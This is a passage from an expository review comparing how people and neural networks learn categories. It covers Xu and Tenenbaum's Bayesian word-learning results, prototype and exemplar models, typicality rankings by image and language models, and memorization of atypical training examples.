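These infants were older than the 12-month-olds in the 1999 experiment, so infants may still go through an earlier stage of applying words narrowly. *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning* reports that 10-month-olds learned names for two new objects after brief exposure. They applied the names to new members of the same categories only when the two objects looked very different and came from very different categories, and even then only weakly. Typicality still matters after 18 months in harder tests. Weaver and colleagues describe one in which toddlers saw a typical and an atypical member of the same category side by side and looked more at the typical one when they heard the label. In another, 21-month-olds recognized a green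 strawberry less accurately than a red one.

The first examples people see of a category affect how accurately and how broadly they apply its name. In 1980 Carolyn Mervis and John Pani taught five-year-olds and adults the names of invented categories of objects. Learners who started with good examples applied the names to new objects more accurately than those who started with poor ones. According to *The blowfish effect* (2019), children and adults also infer a narrower category from an atypical example than from a typical one. If someone points to a blowfish and uses an unknown word, a listener is more likely to think the word means only that kind of fish than if the person had pointed to an ordinary-looking fish.

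### Why three Dalmatians narrow a label

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how the range of examples affects which things people apply a new label to. They told 22 students that a puppet called Mr. Frog spoke another language, and showed them one or three pictures of what he called, for instance, a "fep". The three pictures could show three Dalmatians, three dogs of different kinds, or three different animals. The students then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used peppers and trucks in the same way.

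In a later experiment, 36 children aged three to five answered yes or no to similar questions about toys, with terriers in place of Dalmatians. The table shows the share of new items that people accepted. It uses dogs as the example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples of a "fep" | Adults: other kinds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other kinds of dog | Children: other animals |
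|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one kind | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different kinds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Adults who had seen three Dalmatians labeled "fep" accepted far fewer other dogs as feps than adults who had seen one, although the two extra Dalmatians ruled out no possible meaning of the word. The exemplar model has no obvious way to produce this result, because each stored example adds to a label's summed similarity and so tends to make the model more likely to apply the label to doubtful items.

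Xu and Tenenbaum explain the narrowing as a response to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant "dog", three feps picked at random would probably not all be Dalmatians. In their model, a learner starts with some belief in each possible meaning, called the *prior*, and multiplies it by the probability of seeing those examples if that meaning were correct. For *n* examples drawn at random from a category, this probability is

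P(examples | meaning) = (1 / size of the category)ⁿ

as long as all the examples belong to the category, and 0 if any of them doesn't.

Suppose "fep" can mean only "dog" or "Dalmatian", and there are four times as many dogs as Dalmatians. Suppose also that the learner starts out thinking "dog" is 12 times as likely, because everyday words more often name kinds at that level. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) A random draw from Dalmatians is four times as likely to produce any particular Dalmatian as a random draw from dogs. Seeing one Dalmatian as an example of a "fep" therefore cuts the odds in favor of "dog" from 12:1 to 12:4, a probability of 75%. Three such examples favor "Dalmatian" by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds become 12:64 and the probability of "dog" falls to 16%.

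These results are close to the adults' 76% and 16%, but they don't test the theory, because the two assumed numbers could be chosen to fit. The children's results are a slightly better test. With the ratio of sizes still at four and the starting odds for "dog" lowered to 8 to 3, the calculation gives 40% after one example, as observed, and 4% after three, compared with the observed 6%. The lower starting odds for children fit Xu and Tenenbaum's suggestion that adults' strong preference for words like "dog" comes from long experience with language.

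A single example from outside the narrow kind rules out the narrow meaning. If one of the three feps is a terrier, "fep" cannot mean "Dalmatian", and the learner can be more confident that it means "dog" than after seeing a single Dalmatian. The children's experiment also showed that learners count different objects and not just repetitions of the word. In the one-example condition, the experimenter named the same toy three times, and the children still accepted 40% of the other kinds.

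The formula assumes that someone drew the examples at random from the whole category. If three Dalmatians were the only dogs around, seeing them would be no more surprising if the word meant "dog" than if it meant "Dalmatian", and the odds would stay at 12 to 1. People seem to take into account how the examples were chosen. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum found that children and adults applied a label narrowly when a teacher who knew the word had picked all three similar examples, but more widely when the learners had picked two of the three themselves.

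### Does the narrowing replicate?

People can apply a new label more narrowly after seeing three similar examples than after seeing one. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued that this effect has more to do with attention and memory than with probability. They proposed that people who see three similar pictures side by side compare them and notice the details they share. They first reproduced the effect in adults, who extended the label to 48% of the other kinds (other kinds of dog, for example) after one example and 11% after three of the same kind. When the three pictures appeared one at a time in different places, the effect reversed, with 31% after one example and 53% after three. In a third experiment, people saw up to six similar pictures one after another in the same place. By the Bayesian calculation, the extra examples should have narrowed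 the label further, but people extended it to 52% of the other kinds, compared with 40% after one example.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 600 people and reproduced both sets of results. They concluded that the difference came from whether people answered the one-example questions before or after the three-example ones, not from the timing of the pictures. There is some sign of this in Spencer and colleagues' earlier data too. They ran two extra experiments to check whether trial order or an added study period made a difference, and the gap between one and three examples was only 8 points in one and 4 in the other. The narrowing is real, but its size depends on task details that the simple calculation leaves out. For example, a person who has just seen one Dalmatian called a fep may take a set of three as a deliberate hint.

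### When the label and the similarity disagree

In 1989 Lance Rips asked people about a round object whose size was midway between a large quarter (a US coin) and a small pizza. People tended to choose the quarter when asked which the object was more similar to, but the pizza when asked which it was more likely to be, because pizzas come in many sizes and quarters don't.

People could give this answer just by knowing that pizzas vary more than quarters, without a deeper theory of coins. In *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, Stewart and Chater tested people on an item exactly halfway between the nearest members of two categories, one more varied than the other. When the training items appeared one at a time, people put the new item in the less varied category, as an exemplar model predicts. When Stewart and Chater made the difference in variability more obvious,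 people put it in the more varied category instead. Rips's result also depends on how people approach the task. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman reported in 1994 that they could reproduce it only when people had to think aloud as they decided, and that people's labels otherwise followed similarity.

Frank Keil's experiments, published in 1989, tested whether children relabel something when its appearance changes. Children heard about a raccoon that doctors had dyed black with a white stripe and given a sac of smelly fluid, and saw a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk. The youngest children mostly called it a skunk, while older children mostly insisted it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffeepot made into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted the new label. By the later years of primary school, children apparently think that something other than appearance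 makes an animal what it is, and that this isn't true of a coffeepot.

Adults are less consistent about this than the raccoon story suggests. Rips also described a birdlike creature that came to look like an insect after contact with chemical waste. People rated it as more similar to an insect but still more likely to be a bird. In 2007 Hampton and two colleagues found the same split when each person gave both ratings, although individuals differed a good deal. The split disappeared when separate groups gave the two ratings, and few people thought the creature had kept its original identity. Asking one person both questions may suggest to them that the answers should differ.

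Similarity also affects people who have a perfect rule. In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks gave people a rule for sorting cartoon animals and let them practice. People made many more errors on new animals that closely resembled a practiced animal from a different category, even though the rule always gave the right answer. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) addresses the same problem, using the bird and the bat as an example of lookalikes from different categories.

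### Extending a pattern beyond the examples

People bring their knowledge of raccoons and coins to the experiment, but they can also go against similarity in categories they have only just learned. Michael Erickson and John Kruschke taught people to sort rectangles of different heights, each containing a vertical line. Height decided the label for most of the rectangles, and a few exceptions had labels of their own. In papers from 1998 and 2002, they reported that people applied the height rule to new rectangles outside the trained range, even when the most similar trained rectangle was an exception. Supporters of exemplar models proposed a modified model to explain this, but in 2008 Erickson, Kruschke and a colleague published new data that the modified model did not fit.

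Conaway and Kurtz (2016), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, removed the exceptions and used a simpler design. Students learned to sort squares by size and shade. One category might contain small light squares and large dark ones, while the other contained only small dark ones. Nobody saw large light squares until the test. These were closer to the category with two groups, so both prototype and exemplar models predict that people will put them there. The central test item was an average distance of 1.67 from that category and 3 from the other. With a sensitivity of 1 and both categories equally frequent in training, those distances give a probability of about 0.79 that people will put the item in the category with two groups.

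Most of the students did as predicted, but 9 out of 30 consistently chose the more distant category. In two further experiments, 8 out of 30 and 14 out of 31 did the same, making about a third of the students across all three. These students who chose the more distant category seem to have noticed that size and shade were related in opposite ways in the two categories, and to have extended the pattern into the empty corner.

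These students also gave consistent answers in other regions that training had not covered, so they weren't guessing. Of the 14 in the last experiment, only 2 rated the new squares as more similar to members of the category they chose than to members of the other category. Conaway and Kurtz did not rule out that these students had worked out a rule in words, although simpler rules would have led to the opposite answer.

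Conaway and Kurtz had predicted the split with a small neural network called DIVA. It learns to reconstruct the members of each category from a compressed code, then gives a new item the label of the category whose reconstruction has the smallest error. With the same settings but different random starting weights and training orders, some runs of DIVA chose the nearer category and others the more distant one. Training examples alone may therefore not determine how a person or a network will label items in a region where there are no examples.

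### A human standard for networks

People's labels set different standards for networks on atypical and borderline items. A penguin or a chicken is atypical but plainly a bird, and adults nearly always label it correctly, though slightly more slowly than a typical bird. A network that calls many penguins "fish" does worse than people, even if its confidence is suitably low. People disagree about whether a borderline item such as bookends is furniture, and they change their minds, so a network that is 99% confident in either answer is more certain than people are.

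Whether we should expect a network to call a kiwi a bird depends on its training examples. Adults who learned a new word from Dalmatians alone extended it to 16% of the other dogs, while adults who learned it from three different kinds of dog extended it to 91%. A network that has seen only songbirds and rejects the kiwi has missed the intended category, but it has not necessarily generalized worse than a person would from the same evidence. If a network trained on songbirds, penguins and ostriches rejects the kiwi, it is much more likely to have generalized worse than a person would, because its examples were about as varied as those the second group of adults saw.

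Even this comparison favors people, because Xu and Tenenbaum's students already knew what dogs were and only had to work out which familiar category the new word named, while a classifier trained from scratch has to learn the category and its label together. Prior knowledge also helps people label unfamiliar members. An adult who has never seen a kiwi can still look for feathers and a beak, and may know that some birds don't fly. To compare how people and networks learn, rather than how much they already know, an experiment would have to teach both groups the same unfamiliar category from the same examples and test them on the same new members.

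## Do networks grade category members as people do?

People rank the members of a category from good examples to poor ones. An image classifier's training labels contain no such ranking, because every photograph of a teapot has the same label, "teapot". The network could still be most confident about the teapots people find most typical and least confident about those they rate as poor examples, since typical members share more features with the rest of the category.

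### Ranking photographs of one kind of object

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) made an early comparison of networks with people in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*. They chose eight everyday categories and searched the web for 16 varied photographs of each, all showing a single large object. They excluded photographs from the networks' training set, in case a network gave high scores to pictures it had already seen. Thirty people read the instructions from Rosch and Mervis's experiment, then rated how well each photograph fit their idea of the category, from 1 to 7.

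The three networks, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, date from 2012 to 2014. Each had learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to assign one of 1,000 labels, which included all eight category names. For a photograph of a teapot, Lake and colleagues took the network's softmax probability for "teapot" as its typicality rating, even if another label had a higher probability. They compared the network's typicality order with people's using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

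| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
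| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

When Lake and colleagues split the raters randomly in half, the two halves' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92, roughly the highest score a network could reach. The networks scored well below that but far above the older method in the last column, which counts small local patterns in a picture. That method was also trained on ImageNet photographs of these categories, so a large collection of examples is not enough to produce a human-like ranking, and the features matter too.

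Lake and colleagues averaged each layer's response to 1,300 training photographs of a category and ranked the new photographs by how close their responses were to that average. The correlation between these rankings and people's ratings rose steadily with depth. At the top layer it was 0.67 for both networks they analyzed, the same as for the networks' own output.

GoogLeNet recognized images more accurately than AlexNet, but its average correlation with people's ratings was slightly lower. In the yearly ImageNet contest, which counts a network as correct if the right label is among its five guesses, a group of GoogLeNets had an error rate of 6.7%, compared with 16.4% for a group of AlexNets.

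Some of the disagreements between people and the OverFeat network have plausible explanations. People rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, and OverFeat did the opposite. ImageNet has oddly few bed pillows, so the network's ranking may match its training data. People also rated clean yellow bananas as more typical than other bananas, while OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that people compare bananas with an ideal, and most real bananas fall short of it. In a few cases the network ranked a different label higher, labeling a red bathtub as a dining table and a blue coffee mug as a bucket.

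Lake and colleagues got similar results with raw scores (logits) instead of probabilities, but *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021) reports that in the later networks VGG16 and ResNet50, photographs with the same raw score for a category could differ a good deal in how typical they looked. Distance from a category prototype was a better guide to typicality. This comparison was qualitative, so the evidence is weaker than a set of ratings.

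The bird example shows how a raw logit can mislead. The linear layer described earlier gives the seabird a "bird" logit of 3.4 and an average songbird only 0.4, even though the seabird is much further from the average songbird. This happens because the layer omits the term that depends on the item's own position. Softmax corrects the order in this example, giving the songbird a "bird" probability above 0.99 and the seabird only 0.007.

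### Ranking kinds within a broad category

A network that is fairly good at ranking photographs of teapots by how typical they are might still be bad at ranking robins, chickens and penguins by how typical they are of birds. Vemuri and colleagues tested the second kind of ranking for 27 broad categories, including birds, trees, kitchen utensils and weather. For the human ranking, they used the share of 250 people who named each item.

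To get a network's ranking, they collected photographs of each item and replaced most of the backgrounds with plain white. They averaged the embeddings of all the robin photographs to represent the robin, did the same for every other bird, and averaged the results to get a prototype of a bird. The more closely an item's embedding pointed in the same direction as the prototype, the more typical they took it to be for the network. (This measure is called *cosine similarity*.)

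The vision models' rankings were almost unrelated to people's. The best model, a large vision transformer called ViT-Huge, had an average correlation of 0.146, and AlexNet, the oldest, had 0.140. In a trial run on birds with VGG19, averaging the photographs raised the correlation. It was 0.24 with averages, compared with a mean of 0.09 over 100 attempts that each used one randomly chosen photograph per bird. Those attempts ranged from −0.25 to 0.47.

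Language models did considerably better. Here Vemuri and colleagues used the embedding of each item's name, such as "robin", and again measured how close it was to the category average. The best model, MiniLM, had a mean correlation of 0.43. GloVe, a much simpler and older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, scored 0.42, while XLNet scored only 0.09. (All of these models turn text into embeddings. Newer language models that answer questions in words allow other tests.)

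Among pairs of one language model and one vision model, the combination of MiniLM and AlexNet correlated best with the human rankings, at 0.50. Some of the gain over a single model is automatic, because Vemuri and colleagues fit a weighted sum of the two models' scores to the human rankings, and adding a second score can't make the fit worse. The photographs did seem to add information for some categories, most clearly for kitchen utensils and weather.

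They also tested CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with captions. Its embeddings of photographs correlated with people's rankings at 0.26, well above the figure for any network trained on ImageNet alone, and its embeddings of names correlated at 0.41. But CLIP's direct score for how well a photograph matches the category name correlated at only 0.10. A network can therefore contain information about typicality that doesn't show up in the score it would use to choose a label.

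### Why the two results differ

The gap between 0.67 and 0.15 most likely comes from the level of the category. Lake and colleagues' networks had learned "teapot" as a label. "Bird" was not among the ImageNet labels, although the robin, the hen, the ostrich and the king penguin each had one. Training on such labels rewards a network for separating robins from other birds but does not directly reward it for grouping birds together. Peterson (2018) cites an earlier finding that deep networks' representations lack important information about categories, which fits this explanation.

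The change from output probabilities to distances probably doesn't explain the different results, because Lake and colleagues got the same correlation of 0.67 when they ranked photographs by their closeness to an average embedding. But their raters judged the same photographs that the networks received, while the 250 people in the other data set named items without seeing any photographs. How often people name an item depends partly on how familiar the word is. Language models may have an advantage on this measure because text carries information about familiarity, while photographs carry little. The white backgrounds also made the photographs unlike the networks' training data.

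Vemuri and colleagues propose two further reasons for the language models' lead. Image networks may rely heavily on local texture, whereas people rely on shape, and writers often mention a thing's attributes alongside its category. They suggest collecting people's ratings of the photographs themselves, which would remove one difference between the studies. Using a network trained on the label "bird" would remove another.

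*What is the doggest dog?* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) reports a more favorable result for broad categories. Filus and Domańska used three methods to find the most and least typical members of categories such as "bird" and "fish" according to 42 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks came from several families, including vision transformers and older designs. According to the abstract, the results agreed to a significant degree across networks and were largely in line with people's choices. One method depends on a random starting point, and the released code (iitis, 2024) repeats it 500 times for each network and category.

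These results can be consistent with Vemuri and colleagues' low correlations, because it is much easier to agree about the extremes than about the whole order. Suppose people and a network each rank ten birds by typicality and agree on the best and worst examples. If the network ranks the other eight in the reverse of people's order, the rank correlation is −0.02. A network could therefore reliably rank a robin above a penguin but fail to rank ducks, chickens and vultures as people do.

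### How typicality can arise without ratings

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows how a network can come to rank items by typicality when its training contains no explicit information about typicality. The network is simple enough to solve exactly. Given an item, such as a canary, it predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. It is linear, so each layer only multiplies and adds. Its weights start small and random, and training adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors.

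What the network learns depends on the table of associations between items and properties in its training data. A standard operation called *singular value decomposition* splits such a table into a sum of simpler ones:

table = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term represents one distinction, such as animals versus plants or birds versus fish. The list *v* gives each item a position on that distinction, the list *u* gives each property a weight, and the number *s* is the distinction's strength. The superscript T means that the entry for an item and a property is the item's position times the property's weight times *s*.

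Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position in *v*, and treat the list *u* as the category's prototype. Each can be calculated from the other:

typicality of an item = sum of (property weight × the item's value on that property) / *S*

weight of a property = sum of (item typicality × the item's value on that property) / *S*

Here *S* is the strength *s* multiplied by the number of training items. An item is typical if it has the properties that matter for the distinction, and a property matters if typical items have it. These definitions depend on each other, but the decomposition and training each determine which items are typical and which properties matter at the same time.

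In the invented example below, 1 means an animal has a property and −1 means it doesn't. The last row and column come from the decomposition, whose strongest distinction has an *S* of 3.22.

| | Feathers | Beak | Flies | Swims | Gills | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.68 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Salmon | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.68 |
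| Property weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.50 | |

The robin's typicality as a bird is (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.50) / 3.22, or 0.68. The penguin scores lower because it swims and does not fly. The salmon is at the other end of the scale, as a typical fish. Nobody specified for the network which animals were birds or which properties define a bird.

The theory also predicts that the network learns strong distinctions first, because the time it takes to learn a distinction is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. In the example, the next distinction, which sets the penguin apart from the other two animals, has an *s* of 2.15. The network therefore learns how birds differ from fish before it learns how penguins differ from other birds. In between, its prediction for whether a penguin flies is 0.35 × 3.22 × 0.25, or about 0.28, although the correct value is −1. The error disappears once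 the network learns the second distinction. Saxe and colleagues show the same kind of temporary error when the network predicts that a salmon can fly, and compare it with young children's belief that worms have bones.

A network learns a category in this way only if enough items share enough properties. In a large data set with a good deal of noise, Saxe and colleagues measure a category's *coherence* as

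coherence = signal × (items in the category × properties they share) / √(all items × all properties)

The signal is larger when the shared properties are common inside the category and rare outside it. If coherence is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. When there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties and the signal is 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With only 20 such items, coherence falls to 0.63 and the network can't learn the category.

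In this theory, the most typical bird is the one furthest from the fish, so the robin is more typical than the average of the robin and the penguin, which is at 0.47. Rosch and Mervis's finding that typical members have weaker associations with other categories is consistent with this. But a psychologist's prototype model gives the highest typicality to an item at the center of the category, so the two accounts disagree about a robin that is even less like a fish than an ordinary robin. Saxe and colleagues' network also receives the identity of each item and learns its list of properties, whereas an image classifier has to find useful features in a photograph. The theory explains why typicality can emerge, but doesn't predict how closely an image classifier's ranking will match people's.

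### Which category model predicts people's labels best?

Researchers can also test prototype and exemplar models on ordinary photographs, using a network's embedding as the psychological map. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, did this with CIFAR-10H, a data set of 511,400 labels from 2,570 people for 10,000 small photographs, or about 51 labels per photograph. People chose among ten labels, including "bird", "cat", "ship" and "truck". The data show how people's choices were divided for each photograph, for example 60% "dog" and 40% "cat".

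Battleday and colleagues fit prototype and exemplar models to these choices using five kinds of features, from raw pixels to the embeddings of two image classifiers. Most of the models could rescale each feature, much as attention weights do, to match people's choices better. The researchers tested each model on photographs not used to fit it.

The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. All the models predicted people's labels well from the classifiers' embeddings and poorly from pixels. With the embeddings, prototype and exemplar models did about equally well. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that prototype models outperform exemplar models, but the published version reports only that they perform comparably.

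Even a tie with exemplar models is a better result than prototype models get in most laboratory experiments, and Battleday and colleagues used simulations to explain it. When embeddings have few dimensions, the simple boundaries of a prototype model often can't separate categories with complicated shapes, and an exemplar model does better if it has enough examples. With many dimensions, there are many more ways to draw a simple boundary, and the exemplar model's advantage disappears. The embeddings here had hundreds of dimensions or more.

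The tie may also be due to the embeddings the classifiers had learned, in which flat boundaries separate the categories, because such embeddings favor prototype models. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the two kinds of model were also comparable on pixels and on hand-designed features, neither of which comes from training with labels.

CIFAR-10H is a better record of how people label unclear pictures than of how they treat atypical members. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and people saw them enlarged, so much of the disagreement is about what a blurry picture shows rather than about questions like whether bookends are furniture. People agreed closely on roughly 8,800 of the 10,000 photographs, so the models differ mostly on the remaining 1,200.

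### Building prototypes into a network

In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) replaced the last layer of an image classifier with one that labels a photograph by how close its embedding is to learned points, or *centers*, for each category. With one center per category, the layer is a prototype model, and with 5,000, one for each training photograph in the category, it is their version of an exemplar model. They also tried intermediate numbers of centers. They trained the rest of the network together with the centers, so the embedding could adapt to each kind of layer.

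The networks trained on the correct labels, not on people's choices. Singh and colleagues then compared the networks' probabilities with CIFAR-10H. The table gives averages over ten training runs for two network designs. A lower error means closer agreement with people.

| Last layer | All-CNN accuracy | All-CNN error against people | ResNet accuracy | ResNet error against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
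| Standard | 92.3% | 0.78 | 90.3% | 0.88 |
| One center | 92.3% | 0.55 | 90.3% | 0.72 |
| Several centers | 92.5% | 0.45 | 90.4% | 0.72 |
| 5,000 centers | 92.1% | 0.57 | 90.2% | 0.74 |

Every new layer brought the probabilities closer to people's, with hardly any change in accuracy. For the All-CNN design, agreement with people was highest with about 10 centers per category, and accuracy was highest with about 25. Across 90 trained networks of this design, Singh and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and agreement with people.

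Part of the improvement may have little to do with prototypes. The error measure, cross-entropy, heavily penalizes a network for being sure when people are divided. If 60% of people say "dog" and 40% say "cat", a network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.60 has an error of 0.67. One that gives it 0.99 has an error of 1.85, although both choose the same label. A layer that merely made the network less confident on unclear photographs could therefore lower the error without representing the categories as people do. (Training on people's choices directly lowers the error further, to 0.35 in an earlier experiment with a ResNet.)

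The layers also differ less clearly than their names suggest, because the centers move during training. A single center doesn't have to be the category average, and the 5,000 centers don't have to match any stored photograph. The best evidence here supports a middle position, in which a category has several centers, like the separate songbird and penguin prototypes described earlier.

### Predicting typicality itself

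How people label a photograph does not always match how typical they judge it to be, as Bourne's experiment showed. Inbar and Golan (2025) tested the category models on typicality directly in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*. They used an existing data set in which about 30 people saw five pictures from the same category and chose the most and least typical. After discarding sets with doubtful members, they had 785 categories.

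The embeddings came from five vision transformers: one ImageNet classifier, two models trained on captioned pictures, and two trained on unlabeled pictures. Each embedding had its own prototype model, exemplar model and linear decision-bound model, for a total of 15. The prototype and exemplar models scored a picture by how probable it was as a member of the category, and the decision-bound model used its logit.

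There are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst picture from five, so guessing gets both right 5% of the time. The best of the 15 models, a prototype model on the ImageNet classifier's embedding, matched people's choices 15.3% of the time. Predicting each person's choice from everyone else's is right 32.75% of the time, which is the practical ceiling. The best model got a little over a third of the way from chance to that ceiling. Its lead over the other models was not consistently significant.

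Inbar and Golan tested whether the models tied because they make nearly the same predictions. They generated artificial choices from each model in turn, and only the model that had produced the choices reached the ceiling. The data would therefore have been enough to identify the right model if it had been among the 15. On people's real choices, every model fell far below the ceiling, so people probably don't judge typicality by any of these 15 combinations of embedding and category model.

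Better maps of similarity may improve predictions of how people classify things more than better category models do. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several vision-language models, which take pictures and text, to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks. They used the ratings to make a map with eight axes, which closely matched people's judgments of lightness, grain size and shininess. They then used an exemplar model to predict how people who had learned ten rock categories would classify 120 of the photographs. Maps made from GPT-4o's and Llama 4's ratings gave better predictions than a map made from people's similarity ratings.

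That result is less surprising given that only one or two people rated most pairs, while the models rated all 64,620. The machine-made map is probably a less noisy estimate of what people see. Sanders and colleagues set out to compare maps, not category models, so their exemplar model's success is not evidence against prototypes.

### Does the network itself use prototypes?

A prototype model fitted to a network's embeddings can predict people's choices even if the network itself does not classify by prototypes. In the prototype model, a researcher computes the average embedding for each category and compares new pictures with those averages. The network classifies with its last layer, whose learned weights need not correspond to the averages.

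The first claim needs care if researchers have adjusted the network's embedding to fit people's answers. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how far a good fit can be trusted. They reweighted the embeddings of 20 image networks to best predict 4.5 million human judgments of which of three photographs is the odd one out. They then had each adjusted network generate artificial answers, with as much random variation as people's, and refitted all 20 original networks to each network's set.

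Avitan and Golan simulated answers from a network and tested whether that network predicted them best. It did in less than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of answers, and the errors consistently favored certain networks. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but a small lead for one model is weak evidence that it is the right one. Battleday and colleagues compared category models rather than networks and allowed a simpler kind of reweighting, but the same risk probably applies to small differences in their results.

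Several findings count against the second claim. On the same embeddings, Inbar and Golan's decision-bound models labeled new photographs much more accurately than their prototype models did, so training a layer for accuracy probably moves its boundaries away from the midpoints between category averages. Battleday and colleagues found that their best prototype and exemplar models predicted people's choices better than the classifier's own softmax probabilities, mainly for photographs people disagreed about. That advantage would have been smaller if the last layer already did the same calculation. Singh and colleagues built new layers because, in their description, standard networks learn linear boundaries without explicitly representing the categories.

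Lake and colleagues found that closeness to the category average predicted people's ratings exactly as well as the networks' output did. This evidence looks more favorable, but only a direct comparison of the two rankings could show that the networks' output follows distance from the average. Two rankings can each have a correlation of 0.67 with people's even if the correlation between them is as low as −0.10.

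Maldegem (2025) trained three image networks on distorted dot patterns, as Posner and Keele had done with people. Two of the networks, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, labeled the unseen prototypes more accurately than other new patterns, but none of the three matched the human results. Even a strong advantage for prototypes would not show that a network compares patterns with a stored prototype. Exemplar models can predict the same advantage, as explained earlier, and so can a decision-bound model if the prototype lies far from the boundary.

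Atypical members that were in the training data provide a better test of whether a network simply chooses the category with the nearest average. In the seven-animal example, that rule mislabels the penguin, while a trained boundary labels it correctly. Researchers could look for real training photographs whose embeddings lie nearer to another category's average than to their own category's. If a network labels these correctly, it is not using the nearest-average rule.

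## How do networks label unusual members that were in their training data?

If the training photographs of birds include a few penguins, training corrects the network whenever it labels one a fish. The network gets no such correction for kiwis if it never sees one in training, so results for rare subclasses don't carry over to unseen ones. By the end of training, most networks give nearly all of their training photographs the labels that came with them, including strange photographs and some that were labeled wrongly. Learning the label of one penguin may or may not help the network label other penguins.

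### Common patterns before rare ones

Saxe and colleagues' linear network learned strong distinctions first. Other deep networks similarly tend to learn patterns that many examples share before patterns that only a few have. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) credit this observation to Baldock and colleagues (2021) in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*.

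The usual training method may lead a network to learn common members of a category before rare ones. Each picture pushes up the logit for its correct label in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the network currently gives that label. Suppose the training pictures include 3,000 songbirds and 30 penguins, all labeled "bird", and the network starts by giving each of three labels a probability of one third. The songbirds' combined push is 3,000 × 2/3 = 2,000 and the penguins' is 20, so songbirds determine most of the early changes. Once the network gives songbirds a "bird" probability of 0.99, their combined push is only 30. If penguins are still at 0.1, their combined push is 27, nearly as large.

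*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) identified about 1,000 atypical photographs in CIFAR-10, ones that networks tend to mislabel unless they have trained on them. Together, these photographs contributed about as much to the changes in a network's weights as the far more numerous typical ones did.

Becker and colleagues tracked when a network starts to store information about individual pictures. They gave every training picture a random second label and added an output layer to predict it from the embedding. Training this layer did not affect the rest of the network. Random labels follow no pattern, so the layer can predict them only if the embedding identifies individual pictures. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the layer predicted few of the random labels early in training and about 70% by the end.

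### What one memorized picture is worth

In 2019 Vitaly Feldman proposed that a network often has to memorize training examples to do well on new ones. Engineers had regarded memorization as a fault, because a network that memorizes its training data may do badly on anything new. But many data sets contain many small subclasses, some with only one training picture. A network can't statistically distinguish a lone picture of an unusual bird from a picture of a fish that someone mislabeled "bird". If it ignores both, it will fail on other unusual birds, so it does better to memorize both.

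Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory with the following definition:

memorization of a picture = P(correct label, if the picture is in the training set) − P(correct label, if it is left out)

The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs, which differ because training is partly random. If networks that trained on a penguin photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks that didn't train on it do so 30% of the time, the photograph's memorization score is 0.65. A photograph of an ordinary songbird scores close to 0, because networks label it correctly whether or not they trained on it.

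Because leaving out one picture at a time would take millions of training runs, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the pictures. For each picture, they compared how often it was labeled correctly by networks trained on it and by networks trained without it. The difference was 0.3 or more for about 32% of the pictures, which were considered memorized. Removing all of these from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The gap is modest, but many memorized pictures are ambiguous or mislabeled, so one might have expected them to help less than average.

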